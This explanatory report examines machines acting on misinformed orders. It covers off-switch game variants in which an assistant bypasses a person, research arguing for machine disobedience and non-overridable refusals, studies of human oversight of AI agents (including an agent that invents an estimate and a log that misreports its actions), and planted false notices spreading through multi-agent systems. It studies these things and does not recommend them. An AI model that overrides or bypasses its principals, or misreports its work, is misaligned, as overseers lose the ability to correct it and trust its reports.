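Garber and colleagues changed the off-switch game so that neither side has to know all the facts. In this partially observable version, the person and the machine each make a private observation, then play as before. The researchers looked for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average payoff.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files from her computer, which is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only she knows which version it runs. Another agent writes the code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it is. The table gives the payoff if the code runs. Otherwise, the payoff is 0.

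| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose first that the assistant always waits for her decision. On version 1.0, her expected payoff from running the code is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The four cases are equally likely, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

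Her decisions are correct when the code is modern but wrong when it is legacy code, because she refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it would not. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting for her decision only when the code is modern. The code then runs in three of the four cases, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well if the two cannot communicate.

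If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, she approves the code only if it suits her system, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Without that message, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goals, because she lacks a fact that one word from it would have given her.

Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without any loss, even if it doesn't know the full truth. Formally, the machine's observation is redundant if it depends on the true state only through the person's observation. This is the same condition under which a relay's report adds nothing to the report it received. The person can then achieve alone anything the two could achieve by combining their information, so the machine can always wait for her. If her observation is the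 redundant one, the machine never needs to wait.

In the warehouse, the supervisor and the robot each have information the other lacks. The supervisor has the map and the radio, while the robot has a scanner and is closer to the aisle. The theorem therefore favours neither of them, and the best policy depends on the details, as it does with the files.

### More information can mean less waiting

Since the machine always waits for a person who knows everything it knows, it seems that giving her more information should make it wait more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a variant of the file example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

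| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, she cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code on those two versions has an average payoff of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 across both types of code, so she refuses when the first digit is 1. She approves on version 2.0. The assistant always waits, and the average payoff over all three versions is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

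If she can see the whole version number, she can approve on version 1.1, where type B code is worth 3, and refuse on version 1.0. This helps with type B code but leads to two mistakes with type A, because she would approve it on 1.1, where it is worth −2, and refuse it on 1.0, where it is worth 1. The assistant now does best to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. The average payoff is 8/6, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Her extra information has raised the payoff and halved the number of cases in which the assistant waits.

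The reverse is also possible. In another example, one assistant can tell only whether a program has few bugs or more than a few, while a second can also distinguish some bugs from many. The first waits less often because it cannot separate the cases in which an expert programmer should refuse its help from those in which she should accept it.

Limited communication can also reduce waiting. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the machine makes one of three observations, two of them rare. Without any messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the person which rare observation it made, so that the person can judge those cases well, and it acts alone on the common one. If each rare observation has a probability of 1%, the machine then waits in only 2% of cases. With a third message, it could report every observation and would always wait again. With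 the published payoffs, a machine with two messages could do equally well by always waiting and using one message for both the common observation and a rare one. The result does not depend on this tie, because raising the smallest positive payoff by half makes acting alone on the common observation strictly better.

In all these examples, better information raises the average payoff or leaves it unchanged, if the person draws the right conclusions from the machine's behaviour. For example, when an assistant waits for approval only with type B code, the person can infer from a request for approval that the code is type B. A person who ignores such clues can be worse off with more information, and a machine that served her interests would then have a reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues consider such a person realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate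 beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other.

Garber and colleagues argue that a machine bypassing a person for her own benefit can still be a concern, because a payoff table may leave out part of what she wants. She might want to know what runs on her computer even when her decision would make the result slightly worse, and the payoffs in the file example don't include that preference.

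### What the games assume

The results of the partially observable game depend on several simplifications:

- The person and the machine have exactly the same goals.
- The person is rational.
- They play a single round.
- Asking her costs nothing.
- Both know the rules, including how likely each state is.

An especially convenient assumption is that asking a person causes no delay and takes none of their attention. In the 60/40 example, waiting was worth 4 points more than acting at once, so the machine should not wait if asking would subtract more than 4 points. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results also require this assumption. A longer interaction could change the results too, because the machine's expected usefulness later would give it a further reason to avoid being off now.

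For misinformed orders, though, the last item on the list matters most. The person who deletes the files knows that she doesn't know which kind of code she has, and she weighs the two possibilities correctly. As in Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, nobody holds a false belief. The warehouse supervisor, by contrast, was sure that the aisle was empty. The games explain why two well-meaning parties with incomplete information should sometimes not defer to each other, but they don't cover what a machine should do if it suspects that its own information or the other party's is false.

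### Reasons to refuse

Guide dogs offer a practical precedent. Trainers teach them to disobey a command to cross a road when a car is coming, even though the dog normally follows its handler's instructions. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that cooperative machines need the same ability, and describes a five-step procedure that she developed with Peter Stone for guide robots. Applied to robot 12, with a camera added that can see the technician's platform, it would work as follows:

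1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing goals, above all not to injure anyone.
2. **Local objectives.** It interprets the current order, which is to fetch a pallet from aisle 7.
3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how the supervisor expects it to do this, which is to drive down the aisle with its mast raised.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with both sets of objectives and finds that the mast would hit the platform.
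5. **Mediation.** It proposes an alternative, such as a pallet from another aisle, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

A machine that recognises the plan behind an order can object early. Mirsky gives the example of a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely use. A robot that checked only the present command would make the turn and refuse to cross only at the kerb, whereas one that recognises the plan can suggest another route straight away, and the handler still reaches the destination.

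Mirsky notes that machines that override human instructions are mostly found in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors give reliable, immediate data. In surgery or mental health care, feedback is slower and people's intentions are harder to infer, so designers tend to build machines that comply. She proposes that research start in fully cooperative settings, that designers set clear limits on when a machine may act by itself, and that humans keep ultimate control. She also warns that attackers could turn off a machine's safeguards by persuading it that disobedience is justified.

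A machine that refuses should also have to explain itself, according to Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. This position paper holds that a refusal without reasons is irresponsible, because the user cannot judge whether the machine is right or what she would be liable for if she forced it to comply. Refusing on grounds of safety requires a safety analysis. If the task proves impossible, the machine owes the user a record of what it tried and what happened. Since machines can be wrong, people must be able to override some refusals, and the paper proposes which:

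| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who overrides a refusal must show that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. She cannot override a refusal that protects bystanders, because they have not consented to the risk. The proposal is less settled on whether she can override a refusal that protects her. The table lets her accept the danger, as a surgeon might insist on a risky approach that a medical robot rejects. Elsewhere, however, Slavkovik and colleagues say a blind owner should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car.

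Questioning every order would be slow, so the paper suggests three ways to limit the questioning. Designers can list in advance the orders a machine must reject, or set conditions that trigger a check, such as a low battery or an interrupted task. They can also let the machine learn from a random sample of orders which kinds deserve scrutiny.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe an older set of tests, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, for whether a robot should accept an instruction. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to do it by its role, and would break any norm by doing it. Robot 12's order passes all five tests. None of them covers what the supervisor believes about the aisle or how old his information is, so a robot could apply them perfectly and still carry out a misinformed order.

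### When the machine is wrong about the facts

Override rights exist largely for cases in which the machine is wrong, but the case for refusal relies on examples in which it is right, such as the guide dog that sees a real car. A machine that is confident in false information will also be confident that its disobedience is justified. Suppose robot 12 refuses to enter aisle 7 because an outdated record still places the technician there. The supervisor may know that she has left because he has just spoken to her in the canteen. But the robot would classify the danger as one to other people, and under the proposed table the supervisor could not overrule it.

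We can extend the file example to test how serious this objection is. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant unknowingly mistakes one kind of code for the other 5% of the time, and that a crash loses 100 points instead of 5. In every row of the table below except the last, the assistant waits for the person's decision when it believes the code is modern. The rows differ in what it does when it believes the code is legacy.

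| What the assistant does | Average payoff if it is always right | If it is wrong 5% of the time and a crash costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits without telling her the type | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refuses to run legacy code | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Runs legacy code without asking | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Always tells her the type and she decides | 2.00 | 0.64 |

Refusal gains less than the bolder policies when the assistant is right, but it loses very little when the assistant is wrong, only the benefit of code that would have worked. When the assistant acts alone, its mistakes sometimes put modern code on version 1.0, and the occasional crash outweighs everything it gains. Reporting the type to her fails for the same reason, because this calculation assumes she believes every report. If she knew that one report in twenty was wrong, she would stop running code on version 1.0 and the average would recover to 1.18.

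So the objection is strong against machines that act against orders and much weaker against machines that refuse them. A machine can be given only a veto, while the person keeps her own power to stop the machine. An action then goes ahead only if both allow it. This is a two-person hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, and it shares the drawback of blocking more of the sound orders.

This result depends on inaction being harmless, as it is with the files, where code that doesn't run has a payoff of 0. A guide robot that stops halfway across a road leaves its handler in danger, and a warehouse robot that refuses to move from a fire exit could trap people. A refusal can do as much harm as a wrong action, so designers need to decide in advance what counts as a safe state. A fixed rule that the machine overrides the human is easier to defend when the machine measures the crucial fact itself,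 as aircraft collision-avoidance systems do. Since the Überlingen accident of 2002, pilots must follow these systems over a controller's instructions.

Pausing and asking are milder than refusing, and whether they help depends on where accurate information is available. At 10:02 the warehouse map was one minute from its next update, so a robot that waited for the update before entering any aisle would have received a record that showed the technician. No pause, however long, would have corrected the wrongly scanned badge. Asking the supervisor to confirm the order would not have helped, because he relied on the same map. Asking the technician, or anyone who could see the aisle, would have caught either error.

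A question is also more useful if it gives the reason for asking. If the machine only asks "Confirm aisle 7?", the supervisor may just repeat what he already believes. He can see what to check if it asks, "The map is four minutes old and the repair permit for aisle 7 is still open. Has the technician left?" In the file example, the payoff is 1 when the assistant only waits and 2 when it also passes on what it knows. Each question takes time and adds to approval fatigue, so it makes sense to save questions for orders that would do lasting harm if the facts were wrong, and for orders that rest on old or conflicting records.

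Acting against an order is the hardest option to justify. If the robot believed that aisle 7 was occupied and fetched a pallet from aisle 8 instead, it would enter an aisle that nobody had considered. It would also create a new false belief further up the chain, because the supervisor would still expect it in aisle 7 and watch the wrong place.

### Developers' written instructions

AI companies now publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow a chain of command consisting of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Model Spec opens with broad aims such as preventing serious harm, but OpenAI does not intend this opening as a direct instruction. Nor does it want its models to autonomously pursue the company's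 goal of benefiting humanity. This approach is more cautious than the guide-dog procedure, in which the machine weighs each order against a standing mission of its own.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's Claude models, apart from some specialised ones that it does not fully fit. Claude's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should take into account. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, lists them as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice or cybersecurity, and wants it to put them ahead of more general forms of helpfulness because they often reflect knowledge or context that Claude does not have by default. The same logic applies in the partially observable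 game, where the side that knows more should decide. But Anthropic also wants Claude to recognise that the deeper intention behind the guidelines is for it to behave safely and ethically, and that they should never conflict with the constitution.

A chain of command settles whose instruction prevails when two conflict. But a misinformed order can come from the top of the chain and conflict with no other instruction, so its rank is no evidence that its facts are right. A model needs some other reason to question such an order, such as finding that a file has changed since the user described it.

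Approvals that arrive through other agents are harder to assess. Suppose an orchestrator tells a second agent that the supervisor has approved the deletion of a customer database. This message is only a report of an approval, and it could be false, garbled or about a different database. If the second agent treats it as the approval itself, the orchestrator in effect gains the supervisor's authority. The second agent could prevent that by checking a signed record of the approval or by asking the supervisor directly.

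An order can be genuine and correctly relayed but still rest on outdated facts. A supervisor may approve deleting a database at 10:00 because a report describes it as an unused copy, and an engineer may put the database into service at 10:05. If one agent relays the approval to a second at 10:10, the second agent can discover that the approval is out of date only by checking whether anyone is using the database before deleting it. That check is worth a short delay because the deletion may be impossible to undo.

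## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

The models in the previous sections depend on a figure for human reliability, such as the catch rate c in the formula for successive checks or the error rate ε in the off-switch game. Psychologists began measuring such rates in flight simulators in the 1990s, and two studies from 2026 measured them for people who supervise AI agents. Most of the measured catch rates are well below the 80% used as an example earlier.

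### The flight-simulation studies

The best-known early experiment is in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

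Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

An omission error means missing an event because the aid did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). A commission error means following a wrong instruction from the aid even though other instruments contradict it. Students with the aid did this in an average of 3.92 of six cases (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. In the earlier formula, c was about 0.59 when the aid gave no alert and 0.35 when it gave a false one, although accurate gauges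 were on the same screen.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the events it handled properly. The aid is therefore worthwhile if all events matter equally, but not if it tends to fail on the events that can do the most harm.

The students thought that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain these errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges. People can evidently know that a source is fallible and still stop checking other sources.

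Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so a written test of their knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

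### Accountability and a second person

If people stop looking because they feel the machine is responsible, making them answerable for the result might help. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 paper on students and commercial pilots, found the same association and reported that those who felt accountable also checked the aid more often. This doesn't show that a sense of accountability prevents errors, because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, and the direct test of whether accountability improves performance found no significant effect.

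Adding a second person seems a more promising safeguard, and hospitals do this when they have two nurses check a dose. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew it in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The pilot also used the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot worked on multiplication problems that stood in for other duties.

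The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs missed far more than that. Skitka's report suggests social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, as an explanation. It cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone.

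The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify what the aid told them, a second that they must verify it, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 in the first and 3.31 in the second. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. Training may have reduced only commission errors because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person no cue to start checking.

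### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose a supervisor examines each order and stops the ones that look wrong. Stopping a misinformed order is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a sound order is a false alarm.

In the standard model, each order gives the supervisor some degree of suspicion. For sound orders this varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and for misinformed orders it varies around a higher value, d′, with the same spread. The number d′ is the supervisor's sensitivity. The supervisor stops every order whose suspicion exceeds a threshold t, so that

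hit rate = Φ(d′ − t) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 2 and t = 1, the supervisor stops 84% of misinformed orders and 16% of sound ones. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers these figures to 50% and 2%. The supervisor is no worse at telling the orders apart in the second case, only more reluctant to stop them.

The best threshold depends on how common misinformed orders are. If they make up a share p of all orders, and a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the lowest average cost comes at

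t = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 1 when half of all orders are misinformed and 3.3 when one in 100 is. The table shows the results of using each threshold on 1,000 orders, of which 10 are misinformed.

| | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed orders stopped, of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Sound orders stopped, of 990 | 157 | Fewer than 1 |
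| Wrong decisions in total | 159 | 10 |

A diligent, attentive supervisor who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore let nine of the ten misinformed orders through. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold falls back to 1, and it is worth stopping 157 sound orders to catch eight misinformed ones. But a supervisor who hears a complaint about every needless delay and seldom learns about a miss is likely to treat the two as equally harmful.

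Warnings and reminders mostly move the threshold, so they produce more false alarms along with more hits. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires better evidence, which raises d′. In the flight simulator, that evidence was available at a glance on the gauges. In aisle 7, it was not on the screen, so d′ was zero. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so a more suspicious supervisor who relies on the map alone would just stop more trips of every kind.

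### Experience with AI

People also differ in how readily they follow a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this in a national-security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

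People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. People's responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

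The experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training, so it does not show that a short introductory course on AI would make reliance worse before a longer one made it better. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, who may behave differently from officers who use a targeting system such as the US military's Maven every day.

### Overseeing a coding agent

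Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge finished work that they did not do. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described approving commands or asking for another fix without thinking about what the agent was doing. One noticed how little she was checking only when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

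The main experiment had 36 participants, most of whom rated their skill in the programming language Python as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two functions were correct, two had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, edit it, run their own tests and question the agent.

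Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success, so a manager would have learned very little by asking participants how sure they were.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again did not necessarily expose this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

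| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Handed a function with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the second and third stages, where people chose a generic check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants saw the evidence but misread it. In nearly all of these cases, participants would have satisfied a rule that requires a reviewer to "do a check".

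Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI tools. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. Knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured, may therefore be less useful for this job than programming skill. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

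Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect immediately followed a task with failed checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A threshold that falls after a failure and rises again after a success would produce this pattern. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

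Feedback had a clearer effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their functions were correct. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may come from practice, and one participant said the feedback made them suspect a trap.

The researchers also looked for signs that could reveal poor oversight as it happens. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably indicate it. People who fixed a defect spent more of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that counts clicks and keystrokes could misclassify the better supervisors as idle. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were, at least when comparing the same person's answers across tasks.

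### Changing what the supervisor sees

Better displays might direct people to the right evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a running trace of its steps with summaries and screenshots.

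In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made up an estimate. Half of the affected participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. In another task, the agent added two items to a shopping cart but the log listed three, and the participant read the log and believed it. Like the warehouse supervisor, this participant had a false report, but could have checked the cart in the browser.

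For the second study the researchers designed three summaries by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text explained its answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides that process.

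The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that listed each requirement in the specification, marked it as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged two right answers and two wrong answers with each display. When they spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall, 37 of 48 judgments (77.1%) were correct with the new display, compared with 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace.

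The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so this small gain did not come from catching more errors. It came from two right answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary trace. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

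The added confidence may have arisen because the researchers based the marks on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. Participants who wanted an independent check had to open the browser, and many of them redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have made the results of the two displays more similar.

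### Small samples and artificial tasks

A study with 12 participants can miss a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the new display's effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the experiment doesn't show that the display is useless. The coding study is larger, but its fix rate of 39% is compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 51%, even if its 71 tasks are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because nearly every participant contributed two tasks. The rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and nobody knows where the defects of real coding agents fall in that range.

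Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in real work. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 events in 100, a third of the coding tasks had silent defects, and half of the answers in the display study were wrong. A warehouse map may be wrong about an aisle only once in thousands of orders. When errors are rare, people have good reason to want stronger evidence before they flag one, so they could catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these experiments.

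Other differences could make real supervisors perform better than the participants did. A participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve much effort, and professionals may know their own system much better than a student knows a simulator. None of the experiments followed people for months, so they cannot show whether supervisors become less attentive as a machine keeps working well, or learn where it tends to fail.

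Participants in the simulator and agent studies could nearly always find the truth by looking at a gauge, reading the code or opening a website. The experiments therefore measure how often people fail to use accurate information within reach. This is their most important gap as evidence about misinformed orders, because a supervisor whose sources all repeat the same mistake would do worse.

### Do oversight requirements help?

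Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that poor human performance makes oversight rules harmful as well as ineffective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds that they rely on people to perform oversight tasks that the evidence suggests people cannot do. Such a policy can legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output. It can also shift the blame for a bad decision from those who chose the system to an official who had little chance of catching the error.

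Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people and let algorithms decide.

The experiments only partly support the common view that oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and that training, more time and better interfaces would change the result. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, agree that automation bias can erode a person's control over an AI system, but propose remedies based on users' understanding and interface design. Training about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third but left omission errors unchanged, which raises doubts about the emphasis in Article 14 of the EU AI Act on keeping overseers aware of the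 bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) likewise warn that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance.

The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, and people who already suspect a problem will stay longer, so giving everyone another five minutes might help much less than this difference suggests. Feedback on actual results looks more promising. An employer could provide it by planting known errors among real tasks, as long as someone removes them before they do harm.

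These remedies weaken Green's argument that people cannot do the job, but several sensible measures did not work, which strengthens his demand for evidence. A second crew member, a "Verify" prompt and a clearer display would all have looked like improvements if listed on a compliance form. The tests he asks for would have to include false information, such as a wrong floor map, as well as misbehaving robots.

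## Experiments with errors passed between AI agents

AI agents instruct each other in text. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that generates text from the text it is given, called its context. The context may contain the user's request, a plan from the orchestrator, messages from other agents and results from software tools. It does not reliably show which statements have been checked and which are assumptions. If an orchestrator writes that a customer database is an unused copy, one agent may plan to delete it, another may write the code and a third may approve the code, all because of that one sentence.

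Four studies from 2026 examined what happens to errors passed between AI agents. In one, a false notice spread to nearly every agent, while in another, errors shrank as each agent revised the previous agent's work. Much of the difference seems to come from whether later agents had another way to find out the truth.

### Adoption and false consensus

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. An agent that writes code for the wrong database has therefore adopted the error even if it never mentions the database's status. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The agents reach false consensus when the average share of them that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of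 rounds, even if they never vote on the claim or discuss it.

In the relay formula, errors came from relays that altered a message. Here they spread because relays copy faithfully. Suppose an agent reads the output of k others that have adopted a claim, and each has an independent probability β of passing it on in one round. The chance that the agent adopts it is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Xie and colleagues estimated β, the probability that one adopter convinces a given agent, at 0.37 for five agents that all read each other. At that rate, three adopters convince the agent 75% of the time. The estimates come from runs in which agents passed along a random codeword. They measure copying more than belief, since no agent had a reason to doubt the codeword.

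The full model adds a rate δ at which agents drop a claim again, and predicts that a rare claim will spread if

βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a manager with four workers. In a one-way chain it is zero, so the test predicts no growth, yet the codeword still reached about 92% of the agents in the chain. Xie and colleagues treat the test as a rough guide, and it is clearly the wrong one for a simple chain of command.

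Their main experiment is closer to a misinformed order. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration into the first agent's standing instructions, then ran teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks. In five frameworks every agent ended up adopting the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. Some teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, which did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

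In the two frameworks where a manager agent coordinates the workers, the infection rate depended heavily on which agent received the notice. It was 100% in both when the manager received it, but 16% and 10% when a worker did, because a worker's error reaches the others only if the manager adopts it.

When the researchers inserted a false claim as a plain message during the work, it rarely reached the final product, except in mathematics problems in one framework, where it did so in 47% of runs. Similar claims presented as company policy or an urgent security fix got through in most runs in five of the six frameworks. The agents evidently gave a lot of weight to apparent authority, which makes misinformed orders a concern because they carry real authority.

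### Errors that shrink along the chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured the mistakes that models made without any planted errors in its main benchmark. Two or three models took turns writing about one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each model received the original request and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers ran 500 chains using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B.

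The researchers split each text into single claims, compared them with reference facts and combined the result with a model's judgement to get an error score between 0 and 1. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last. They measured factual accuracy separately, and it fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Tracking individual claims from one text to the next helps explain both results. The next model corrected 35% of the claims and brought another 19% closer to the facts. It left errors unchanged in 21%, made them worse in 7%, and introduced errors into 4% that had been correct. It also deleted 11% of the claims, so some of the improvement came from removing claims.

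The benchmark has a more serious problem, visible in its published averages. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first texts, and Llama's is identical to the average for the last texts in chains of three. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third, so a lower score at the end could mean that Llama makes fewer errors. A separate comparison of different orders suggests that this difference between models is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, a smaller improvement than the headline figure but a real one if the score is sound. The score is the researchers' own estimate, and they acknowledge that both the reference facts and the model judge can introduce errors.

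The results do not necessarily contradict those of Xie and colleagues. Photosynthesis appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can draw on that knowledge as an independent source when it revises another model's text. It cannot learn from training whether a company moved its data last week. Even in the benchmark, error scores were highest for black holes and the Roman Empire and lowest for photosynthesis and DNA. A technician's location in aisle 7 is much more like the data migration than like photosynthesis, so the more pessimistic experiment is the better guide to misinformed orders.

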